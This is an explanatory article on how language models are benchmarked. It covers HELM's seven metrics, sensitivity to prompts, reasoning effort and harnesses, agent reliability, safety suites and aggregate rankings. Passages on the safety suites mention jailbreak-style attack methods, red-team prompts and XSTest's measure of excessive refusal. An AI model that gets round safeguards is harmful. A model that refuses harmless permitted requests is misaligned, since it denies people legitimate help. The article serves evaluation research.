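An evaluator or developer who follows such advice may tune the prompt to the test. A model could then rank higher because someone worked harder on its prompt. Using identical prompts for every model prevents this. It also suits a buyer whose staff will type plain, untuned requests, but it is less useful to a software company whose engineers will spend weeks on the prompt and want to know what each model can do after that.

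Another option is to standardize the search for a prompt instead of the prompt itself. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tried this with six models on seven of HELM's benchmarks. Their baseline was HELM's plain prompt without examples. They compared it with the same instruction in a more structured layout, a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and two automatic methods that searched for good examples or instructions. They used only training questions for the searches and scored all the results with HELM's own code.

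Averaged over models and benchmarks, accuracy was 60.5% with the baseline prompt and 61.4% with the structured layout. It rose to 66.2% when the models reasoned first, and the automatic searches added another 0.1 points. Most of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from whether the models reasoned before answering. OpenAI's o3 Mini, which reasons with or without being told to, gained 2.3 points from its best prompt, while the small open model Qwen3 4B gained 12.6.

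The gains were uneven, so the order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, GPT-4o rose from 81.1% to 90.7% and overtook Gemini 2.0 Flash, which stayed at about 84%. Other changes were less convincing. On MMLU-Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 0.8 points behind o3 Mini to 2.2 points ahead, but each score had a margin of error of about three points. Aali and colleagues also compared the models by their highest test scores, which favours lucky results, as does publishing only the best of several Arena entries. o3 Mini had the best average rank with both the plain prompts and the highest-scoring ones.

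On simple tests, the choice of prompt now affects scores less than it used to. The research group Epoch AI compared four widely used programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and found that each used its own prompt and default settings. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance could explain the whole range.

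### How long the model may think

Reasoning models brought a different problem, because evaluators can give every model the same prompt and still get very different amounts of work from them. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that OpenAI's o1 produced more than 44 million tokens on seven popular benchmarks, while GPT-4o produced about 5.5 million.

Developers let users adjust how much a model reasons before answering, but they don't use a common scale. For example, Epoch AI's results list "GPT-5 (high)" and "Claude Opus 4.5 (32k thinking)". The first label gives an effort level and the second a token budget, with no public way to convert between them. Each score applies to a model at a particular setting, so a table that gives only the model's name omits part of the test conditions.

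Even the word "high" has no fixed meaning. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on HELM, tested agents (models that use tools over many steps to complete a task). Their "high" setting gave Anthropic's models 4,096 tokens for reasoning, an eighth of the allowance in Epoch AI's label. OpenAI didn't disclose what its levels meant.

Kapoor and colleagues compared four models at a higher and a lower effort setting across nine benchmarks. In 21 of 36 comparisons, accuracy at the higher setting was equal or lower. Some of the benchmarks have 50 tasks or fewer, so chance probably produced some of these reversals, and the models date from 2025. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a model will score best at its highest setting.

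Settings can also get lost on the way to the model. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss through several hosting services and found that one, Amazon Bedrock, never received the effort setting from the intermediary passing on the requests, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on the customer-service benchmark tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

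### The software around the model

An agent also needs software, called a scaffold or harness, that gives it tools, returns their results, controls what stays in its memory and stops it when it gets stuck. The scaffold now plays the role that the prompt did in 2022, and published results are about as patchy as they were then. Kapoor and colleagues searched earlier work on the nine benchmarks in their study and found only two on which anyone had used the same scaffold to test four or more of their models.

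Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five recent models in each of four harnesses. All the harnesses asked for high reasoning effort, though Li and colleagues warn that this may not mean the same thinking budget in each. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a test of difficult command-line work, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra solved these numbers:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead, percentage points |
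|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | +7.94 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | −12.70 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | −17.46 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | −30.16 |

Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, but its swing to a 19-task deficit in PI is much harder to put down to chance. The logs show possible causes of such gaps. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs across two of the benchmarks hung on a final command that never finished. GPT did well in PI partly because it set its own time limits on most commands. OpenHands ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. This happened 55 times, and in 48 of those runs Moonshot's Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command with the content missing. On one task, Kimi had worked out a design that passed in two other harnesses, but OpenHands stopped it before it had written any code. As with the chatty answer in HELM Lite, a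 formatting fault hid what the model could otherwise do.

Smaller experiments need more caution. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a trial with 15 customer-service tasks in which changing the scaffold changed one model's score by up to four tasks. But repeating one test with identical settings also changed the score by two tasks.

The harness's effect may also be shrinking on some tests. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects software-engineering scores that range from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. That comparison mixes two versions of Opus, and scores have less room to differ once every harness does well. But on the harder Terminal-Bench 4, the even newer Claude Opus 5 scored nearly twice as high with the best harness as with the worst.

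Testing a model in its developer's own software can raise its score, but doesn't always produce the highest one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming test SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of three benchmarks, but OpenAI's Codex never gave GPT its highest score. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and the leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do. That seems right, provided the table is labeled to show which of the two was used.

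*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used more than 30,000 agent runs from 22 benchmarks to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well rankings would hold up with new tasks of the same kind. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the underlying models, which also have to hold up with new scaffolds, scored between 0.148 and 0.841.

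Their formula shows why adding questions doesn't fix this. Let *M* be the variance from lasting differences between models, and *S* the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better. With *s* scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks, reliability cannot exceed *M*/(*M* + *S*/*s*). If *M* and *S* are equal, this limit is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four. On the real benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited extra tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097. These estimates are rough, because most of the benchmarks they describe in detail had results from only two or three scaffolds.

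Using more benchmarks improves the reliability of a ranking more than adding tasks to one benchmark. For ranking models across many kinds of agent task, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 if all the tasks come from one benchmark, and 0.75 if the same number of tasks is spread over nine. HELM's designers chose breadth to represent more uses, and on this evidence it also makes the ranking more reliable.

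## Seven metrics for every task

Liang and colleagues chose HELM's metrics much as they had chosen its scenarios, by first listing the candidates. They went through the topics of the main AI conferences and found 32 qualities that researchers study, from accuracy and privacy to creativity and emotional intelligence. They then kept those that an outsider can measure by prompting a model and examining its output.

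This rule removed most of the list. Privacy and eight other qualities depend on how the developer built the model. Interpretability requires access to the model's internals. Security and reliability depend on the wider system in which a company installs the model, and trustworthiness depends on the social setting in which people use it. The seven remaining qualities were accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and answering speed, which HELM counts under efficiency. Liang and colleagues made an exception for the energy and emissions of training, because some developers had published enough information to estimate them.

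So these are the qualities that were feasible to measure in 2022, not necessarily the ones that matter most. Liang and colleagues also deliberately chose general formulas, which are rougher but can be applied almost everywhere. Comparing a model's accuracy for different groups of people, for example, requires knowing who wrote each text or whom it mentions, and few datasets record that.

### Accuracy and calibration

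In HELM's tables, "accuracy" means whatever measure of correctness is standard for the task. For classification and multiple choice, it is exact match. For short written answers, it is usually F1, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced. For summaries, it is ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences shared with a reference summary and proved a poor guide to quality.

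In one of the two search scenarios, the score depends on how the model ranks passages. A passage with relevance grade *r* in position *i* earns *r*/log₂(*i* + 1) points, so a passage graded 3 earns 3 points in first place and 1.5 in third. The evaluator divides the total for the top ten by the total for the best possible order, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the same thing as 60% on a multiple-choice exam. All these scores are averages over test items, so a high score can hide poor results for a small group of users.

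If a model is well calibrated, a company can trust its probabilities and have people handle the doubtful cases. HELM measures calibration by the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers by probability, divides them into ten bins of equal size, and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of right answers:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ/*n*) × |*p*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in bin *i*, *n* is the total number, *p*ᵢ is the average probability in the bin and *a*ᵢ is its accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0.

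Ten answers in two bins are enough to show the calculation:

| Bin | Average probability | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five most confident | 0.90 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Five least confident | 0.50 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. This model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, so without the absolute-value bars the gaps would partly cancel to give 0.10. Liang and colleagues include the bars in their general definition but omit them from the formula for real test data, apparently by mistake.

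A badly calibrated model may still give its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones, which can be useful in itself. HELM therefore also reports selective accuracy, the accuracy on the answers with the highest probabilities, as if the model could decline to answer the rest. One version uses the top tenth of the answers, and another averages over every possible cut-off. Suppose that in each bin above, the three right answers had higher probabilities than the two wrong ones. The top tenth is then a single right answer, so the first version gives 100%. The second averages the accuracies for the top one, the top two and so on up to all ten, which gives 77%, compared with the model's ordinary accuracy of 60%.

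Calibration varied widely in HELM's results, even for the same model. Cohere's largest model had a calibration error of 0.06 on NarrativeQA but 0.341 on HellaSwag, where it was the second most accurate model. Three models from AI21 Labs had calibration errors of roughly 0.5 or more on five of the question-answering tests.

### Robustness and fairness

To measure robustness, the evaluator tests the model on each item and on an altered copy with the same meaning. HELM's standard recipe puts the text in lower case, shortens phrases such as "it is" to "it's", gives each word a 10% chance of a common misspelling, and replaces each space with one to three spaces. The item's score is the lower of the two results:

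Robustness = (1/*n*) Σ min(score on the original, score on the altered copy)

With four questions, the calculation might look like this:

| Question | Original | Altered copy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | 1 |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| 4 | Right | Right | 1 |

The model gets three of the four questions right with or without the typing errors, so its accuracy is 75% in each case. Its robustness is only 50%, because it gets just two questions right in both versions. A model's robustness can never exceed its accuracy, because robustness also requires a correct answer to the original version.

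On the question-answering tests, models typically lost 5 to 10 points under this measure, but TNLG v2 lost almost 34 on NarrativeQA. Liang and colleagues write that they saw no especially large drops among the most accurate models, except on HellaSwag. That is hard to reconcile with TNLG v2's drop, since it was the third most accurate model on NarrativeQA.

HELM also tests whether a model changes its answer when a small edit to the input makes a different answer correct. People have to write these edits, and suitable sets existed for only two core scenarios, the film reviews in IMDB and the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ. Every model did much worse on the edited BoolQ questions. GPT-J, a small open model, scored 55% on accuracy but 3.6% on robustness. A model that always answered "yes" would get a similar result, because it would be wrong on one version of every question. GPT-J's score suggests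 its answers depended very little on the details of the passage.

To measure fairness, HELM again uses altered copies, this time with changes related to social groups. The software replaces words of Standard American English with African American English equivalents, swaps male and female terms, or replaces names associated with one race with names associated with another. It changes the reference answer to match. HELM again scores each item by its worst result.

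Swapping words imitates a dialect only crudely, because a dialect also has its own grammar. Liang and colleagues made the substitutions wherever they could, and they expect the test to overstate differences in treatment rather than miss them.

HELM also assesses fairness by comparing accuracy between real groups, where a dataset identifies them. It has no single formula for this because Liang and colleagues think the right way to combine the groups' results depends on the use. On TwitterAAE, for example, they measured how well models predict tweets in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Meta's OPT (175B) had the best overall result, but it scored 1.506 bits per byte on tweets in White English and 2.114 on tweets in African American English.

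This comparison uses real writing, which is an advantage over swapping words in existing text. But part of the gap may come from the tweets' topics or length rather than dialect. The researchers who built the dataset inferred each writer's group from neighbourhood census data and the words in the tweets, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

### Bias, toxicity and efficiency

Fairness in HELM concerns how often the model is right for different groups. Bias concerns the words it uses, whether or not its answers are right. For gender, the software counts the words in the model's output that appear on a list of 20 male terms or 20 female terms, and compares their shares with an even split:

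Bias = ½ × (|male share − ½| + |female share − ½|)

Liang and colleagues illustrate the gender bias measure with four sentences. One is about a mathematician who leaves "his door open so he can get back easily", and another is about a father, son and daughter playing soccer. The four sentences contain five male words and two female ones, so the bias is ½ × (|5/7 − ½| + |2/7 − ½|) = 3/14, or about 0.214. Scores range from 0 to 0.5, with 0.5 meaning that all the words belong to one gender. The printed calculation has an extra factor of ½, but its result is correct.

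To measure stereotypes, the evaluator repeats the calculation using only the outputs that contain a particular word, such as a profession. Three of the four sentences mention a mathematician. They contain three male words and one female word, so the bias for "mathematician" is 0.25. HELM averages these scores over a list of terms.

The measure of racial bias is much weaker. It counts surnames from lists for White, Hispanic and Asian people, with no list for Black people, and treats Jackson, Johnson and Williams as White. On NarrativeQA, all but three models scored 0.667, the highest value possible with three groups. That score may not reflect strong bias, because a single listed surname in all of a model's output is enough to produce it, and Liang and colleagues found that the models seldom used such names.

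The even split is also a questionable target. If a story has only male characters, a model that answers questions about it faithfully may get the maximum score for gender bias. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had properly checked whether their bias metrics measure bias.

HELM measures toxicity as the share of outputs that Perspective API, an online classifier, estimates to have at least a 0.5 probability of being toxic. In the paper's illustration, the classifier flags one of three outputs, for a toxicity of 1/3. The flagged output is harmless. It completes a sentence about the father of Caspar Weinberger, a US politician, by calling him the "son of an immigrant grocer".

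Liang and colleagues knew about the classifier's faults and chose it partly because other researchers had documented them thoroughly. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement and describes how research came to depend on this one proprietary tool.

Perspective API, the tool HELM uses to measure toxicity, will shut down after 31 December 2026, and its operators will not help users move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to compute HELM's original toxicity metric for a new model. A different classifier would give scores on a different scale, but Liang and colleagues published all the outputs from 2022, so a researcher could rescore the old models with a new classifier.

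Efficiency covers both training and use. The energy for training is the number of chips multiplied by the power of each chip, the training time, and a factor of 1.1 for cooling and other overheads. The total emissions are this energy multiplied by the carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour of the local electricity supply. By these estimates, training BLOOM used about 474 megawatt-hours and emitted 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while training OPT (175B) used 346 megawatt-hours but emitted 127 tonnes. BLOOM's developers trained it in France, where electricity produces far less carbon. The estimates are rough, since many developers did not disclose their hardware or training time.

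How long a user waits for an answer depends on the provider's hardware and on how many other people are using the service, so HELM gives two estimates of speed. The first keeps the provider's hardware and software but removes the delays caused by other traffic. The second assumes the same chips and software for every model. This makes the comparison fairer, but Liang and colleagues could calculate the second estimate only for models whose design was public.

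### What the matrix leaves blank

Sixteen core scenarios and seven metrics make 112 possible pairs. HELM measured 98 of them, or 87.5%:

| Core scenarios | Accuracy | Calibration | Robustness | Fairness | Bias | Toxicity | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (two versions), NarrativeQA, QuAC, BoolQ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
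| MS MARCO (two versions) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CNN/DailyMail, XSUM | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IMDB, CivilComments, RAFT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Eight of the 14 blanks are for bias and toxicity on the four multiple-choice tests, where the model picks an option and writes no text. The other six are for calibration, robustness and fairness on the two summarization tests. If an evaluator alters a long news article, it isn't clear how the reference summary should change, and Liang and colleagues doubted that the scores would be very meaningful.

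The figure of 98 slightly overstates how much HELM measures. On CivilComments the model only labels a comment as toxic or not, and on IMDB it only labels a review as positive or negative. These one-word answers leave almost no room for gendered words or toxic language. HELM still counts bias and toxicity as measured on such tasks, but the scores provide little information about either, and these tasks may help explain why toxicity was so rare in the core scenarios.

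### Are correlated metrics redundant?

For each scenario, Liang and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of metrics correlated across the models. Accuracy, robustness and fairness correlated very strongly in every scenario. An evaluator might conclude from this that measuring accuracy is enough and skip running the altered copies.

Some of this correlation is built into the formulas. Robustness and fairness are both forms of accuracy, with extra conditions for getting a point, so a model that gets few questions right must score badly on all three. If every model lost exactly a tenth of its score when the text changed, the correlation would be perfect and the extra metrics would add nothing. But the losses were not so uniform:

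| Model and test | Type of change | Accuracy, % | Score with altered copies, % | Share kept, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, HellaSwag | Social group | 81.5 | 70.3 | 86 |
| TNLG v2, HellaSwag | Social group | 79.9 | 67.8 | 85 |
| Cohere's largest model, HellaSwag | Social group | 81.1 | 66.0 | 81 |
| TNLG v2, NarrativeQA | Typing errors | 72.6 | 38.9 | 54 |
| OPT (175B), CivilComments mentioning White people | Typing errors | 50.8 | 24.3 | 48 |
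| OPT (175B), CivilComments mentioning Black people | Typing errors | 51.3 | 8.8 | 17 |

OPT's two rows are the most striking. Its accuracy was almost the same for comments mentioning Black people and those mentioning White people. When the comments contained typing errors, its score for those mentioning Black people was barely a third of its score for those mentioning White people.

But OPT's accuracy was close to chance on this test. If a model's answers to the original comment and the altered copy were independent coin tosses, both would be right 25% of the time, which is about OPT's rate on comments mentioning White people. The 8.8% is well below that, so the changes must often have flipped its answer in a systematic way. OPT's low accuracy alone would give a moderator good reason to reject it, but the pattern shows that equal accuracy for two groups doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

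The strength of a correlation also depends on which models are compared. HELM's models ranged from 350 million to 530 billion parameters, and the resulting large differences in general ability affect every score. The correlation is much less helpful to buyers, who usually choose between a few good models with similar accuracy. On HellaSwag, Cohere's model was 1.2 points more accurate than TNLG v2 on the original text but fell 1.8 points behind it when the social groups were changed.

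Measuring calibration added information that accuracy alone didn't provide, since the relationship between the two changed direction between two similar tests. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, with a correlation above 0.8, but had larger calibration errors on HellaSwag, with a correlation above 0.85. Averaging over the two tests would suggest that accuracy and calibration were unrelated.

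Metrics that sound similar can also rank models differently. Models with better fairness scores tended to have worse gender bias, with an average correlation above 0.5 across scenarios. T0++ was the most toxic model in head-to-head comparisons but one of the three least gender-biased, while the largest GPT-3 model was less toxic than most but one of the four most gender-biased. These results deserve less weight than the accuracy results because the bias metric is crude and the toxicity differences were tiny.

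BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias, gave a more worrying example. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain enough information to tell which of two people is the answer, so the correct response is that nobody can know. A biased model may instead choose the person who fits a stereotype. The three most accurate models on BBQ were OpenAI's text-davinci-002 (89.5%), T0++ (48.4%) and TNLG v2 (44.9%), and no other model exceeded 40%. These three were also the only models whose errors on ambiguous questions tended to match social stereotypes, while the other models' errors leaned the opposite way.

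The three most accurate models on BBQ also made the most worrying errors. This may be because a model has to understand a question fairly well before a stereotype can influence its answer, while a weaker model is mostly guessing. But the evidence for a general rule is thin, because two of the three models were only moderately better than guessing between three options. The pattern also didn't hold for questions that contained enough information to answer them. On those questions, every model's errors went against the stereotypes, and the three accurate models were in the middle of the range.

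Robustness and fairness, as HELM defines them, added little to a ranking of 30 very different models. They were more useful for finding failures that accuracy scores didn't reveal, such as TNLG v2's on NarrativeQA. An evaluator with a small budget could test models on altered copies of only a sample of each test's questions, since a drop of 30 points would show up even in a few hundred.

### Reliability apart from accuracy

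More recent work strengthens the case for measuring these qualities separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks and scored them with twelve metrics on the same tasks. The metrics cover consistency between repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, how predictable the failures are, and safety. It found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

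In HELM, more accurate models were also more robust. Rabanser and colleagues asked how much reliability improved as models became more capable. Both findings can hold, because reliability can rise with accuracy but far more slowly. Two benchmarks are limited evidence, but the result is a reason not to use accuracy as a stand-in for reliability.

Two agents with the same average accuracy can differ in consistency. Suppose one always succeeds at five tasks out of ten and always fails at the other five, while the other has an even chance of success at every task. Both average 50%. A company could give the first agent the five tasks it can do and keep people on the rest, but it would have to check all the second agent's work. HELM's main experiments couldn't detect this difference, because they measured accuracy as an average and repeated each test only to vary the examples in the prompt.

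*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of such methods, also recommends examining everything an agent does during a task, since it may reach the right result through harmful steps. It further recommends recording how serious each violation is. Most of an agent's failures may be harmless while a few are catastrophic, so two agents that break the rules equally often can pose very different risks.

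Artificial Analysis also measures several qualities on the same items in its Decision Index, for models that choose from fixed options and give a probability for each. It reports accuracy, calibration, speed and cost, and tests whether a decision changes when someone rewords the question. On most of the index's tests, each question earns a Decision Score:

Score = 50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives its chosen answer, and *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a probability of 0.9, a right answer scores 99.5 and a wrong one 9.5. With a probability of 0.6, they score 92 and 32. A wrong answer scores much lower when the model is confident in it, and a model's average score is highest when its probabilities match its actual chances of being right.

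The formula also sets how much calibration counts relative to accuracy. A model that gives every answer a probability of 0.9 and gets 66% of them right averages 68.9 points. If it gave each answer a probability of 0.66, matching its accuracy, it would average 71.8. Being overconfident by 24 percentage points lowers its score by about 3 points, roughly as much as a well-calibrated model would lose if its accuracy fell by four or five percentage points. Some users would want a heavier penalty for overconfidence, for example if nobody checks the model's answers.

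To test the effect of rewording, Artificial Analysis moves or rephrases the options or negates the question. The score is 0 if the model's preferred option changes. Otherwise it is 1 minus the range of that option's probability across the versions, after adjusting for chance. With two options, a probability that varies between 0.7 and 0.9 gives a score of 0.6. Unlike HELM's robustness, this score doesn't depend on whether the decision is right, so a model that is always wrong in the same way can score 1. This avoids the built-in correlation with accuracy but makes the score useless on its own.

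### Admitting ignorance

Such measures of calibration need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services no longer disclose. Evaluators can still check whether those services' models admit when they don't know something. AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 open-ended factual questions, does this by scoring hallucination separately from accuracy. It defines a hallucination as a confident wrong answer where the model should have admitted that it didn't know.

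Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first gives wrong answers to the remaining 40, while the second declines to answer them. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but the first has a much higher hallucination rate. A lawyer looking up precedents would strongly prefer the second model, because a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination 5%. The two should be reported separately because either one alone is easy to exploit. A model could avoid hallucinating by declining every question, or gain accuracy from lucky guesses by answering every one. Abstention is still a coarser measure than calibration, because it shows whether the model answered but not whether it was 55% or 95% sure.

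The index instead includes safety in the task score. In AutomationBench-AA, an agent operates business software in 657 tasks and earns no credit for a task if it breaks a rule. This stops a model from gaining points by completing the job in a forbidden way. But an agent that does the whole job and breaks a rule gets the same zero as one that achieves nothing, so a buyer can't tell from the score alone whether a model is unsafe or merely incapable.

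### Safety suites

HELM's developers, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), now test safety mainly with separate benchmarks. In November 2024 they introduced a suite of five safety tests. HELM's later general leaderboards dropped several of the original seven metrics, though the guide to the project's software, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, still lists efficiency, bias and toxicity as available.

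The reason was a lack of common testing, much as with HELM itself. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) cites Röttger and colleagues, who counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 and found that developers had used only 12 of them on leading models by March 2024. Outside tests were often opaque too. The UK's AI Safety Institute, for example, published results for five models without naming them.

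One of the five tests is BBQ. HarmBench has 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons, and SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as suicide. Anthropic Red Team takes 995 prompts from conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. XSTest pairs harmless requests that only sound dangerous with similar ones that are dangerous, as Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* explains. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on HarmBench but badly on XSTest, so the suite measures excessive caution as well as harm.

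The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores from the October 2025 version, on a scale from 0 to 1. All of these models have since had successors:

| Model | Average | HarmBench | XSTest | BBQ accuracy | SimpleSafetyTests | Anthropic Red Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
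| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

HarmBench accounts for nearly all the differences between these averages. Without it, all six models would average between 0.95 and 0.98. The AIMS website, which publishes models' answers to individual test items, now marks HarmBench as saturated, along with SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and XSTest. That label would have fit HarmBench poorly in October 2025, when its scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98.

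The original HarmBench test disguises its harmful requests with 16 attack methods, but the HELM version makes them directly, according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*. GPT-5's score of 0.98 therefore shows that it refused plain requests, but not how it would respond to someone determined to get around its safeguards.

Results on BBQ have also changed since 2022. The best models now make so few mistakes that there is little left to analyse for stereotypes. The table lists only accuracy, but in HELM's first results the most accurate models on BBQ made the most troubling mistakes. For a model like Llama 4 Maverick, which still got 7% of the questions wrong, it would be useful to know whether the errors tended to follow stereotypes or go against them.

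## Combining many results into one ranking

Readers of a broad suite usually want to know which model is best overall, so its designers have to combine many results into a single number, called an aggregate score. One example is the average in the HELM safety table, which depended mostly on HarmBench. Other ways of combining the same results can rank the models differently.

### Five ways to combine results

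The simplest aggregate is the mean of a model's test scores. It is easy to understand and doesn't depend on which other models were tested. But it treats a point on one test as equal to a point on any other. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, notes that the leading models' scores lie between 50% and 80% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, while scores on the programming test HumanEval run from 40% to 99%. In an average, the test with the wider spread has more influence on the ranking, whether or not it matters more.

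In a weighted index, the evaluator decides how much each test counts:

Index = Σ *w*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the model's score on test *i*, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. If one test has a weight of 0.15 and another 0.05, a point gained on the first offsets three points lost on the second. The mean score gives every test equal weight, so choosing it is also a judgment about what matters.

Mean win rate ignores the size of the scores and counts only which model did better:

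Mean win rate = (1/*k*) Σ (rivals beaten on scenario *i*)/(*n* − 1)

HELM ranked models by mean win rate in 2022, and HELM Lite kept the method. A model's mean win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that it wins, averaged over scenarios. HELM Lite scores multiple-choice answers by exact match, short answers by F1, and translations by BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. Liang and colleagues thought it dubious to average such different units, whereas a win means the same thing on every scenario. They admitted that a mean win rate can't be interpreted in isolation, because it depends on which models are compared. GPT-4 had the highest mean win rate in HELM Lite, although other models beat it on at least five of the ten scenarios.

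Ratings from paired votes are also based on wins. Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Elo system from chess. In Elo, a model rated *R*₁ beats one rated *R*₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)), so a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. After each contest, the winner gains points and the loser loses the same number, and the ratings change more when the result is unexpected.

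Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, uses benchmark scores instead of human votes, treating each benchmark as a series of matches in which the model with the higher score wins. The system covers 288 models and 452 benchmarks, grouped by the kinds of work a bank does. Three properties of the benchmark determine how far a match moves the ratings: how well it separates the top models, how many recent models have a score on it, and how new those models are. Hudson scales each property from 0 to 1 and multiplies them, so a benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 has a weight of only 0.054, even though it separates the top models very well. The method therefore drops saturated tests automatically, but it also gives little weight to specialized tests that few developers have run, such as a compliance test that a bank may need.

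Item response theory comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams and examiners still want to compare them. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

Expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

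*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4 can behave quite differently:

| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
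| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A difference of ten ECI points means 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. The formula allows for this, so a large gap on a steep test doesn't count for more than it should. Epoch AI looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores, and can include a model that has taken only some of the tests. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. (Other evaluators use the theory to save money by asking fewer questions.)

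### How weaker models can change the winner

Suppose a suite has three scenarios and two models, A and B. A beats B on two of the three, so A leads by a mean win rate of 0.67 to 0.33. The evaluator then adds C and D, which rank below both on the first two scenarios and between B and A on the third:

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70.0 |
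| B | 75 | 65 | 64 | 68.0 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 63 | 57.7 |
| D | 55 | 45 | 62 | 54.0 |

Each model now has three rivals, and the win rates of A and B become:

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.67 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.78 |

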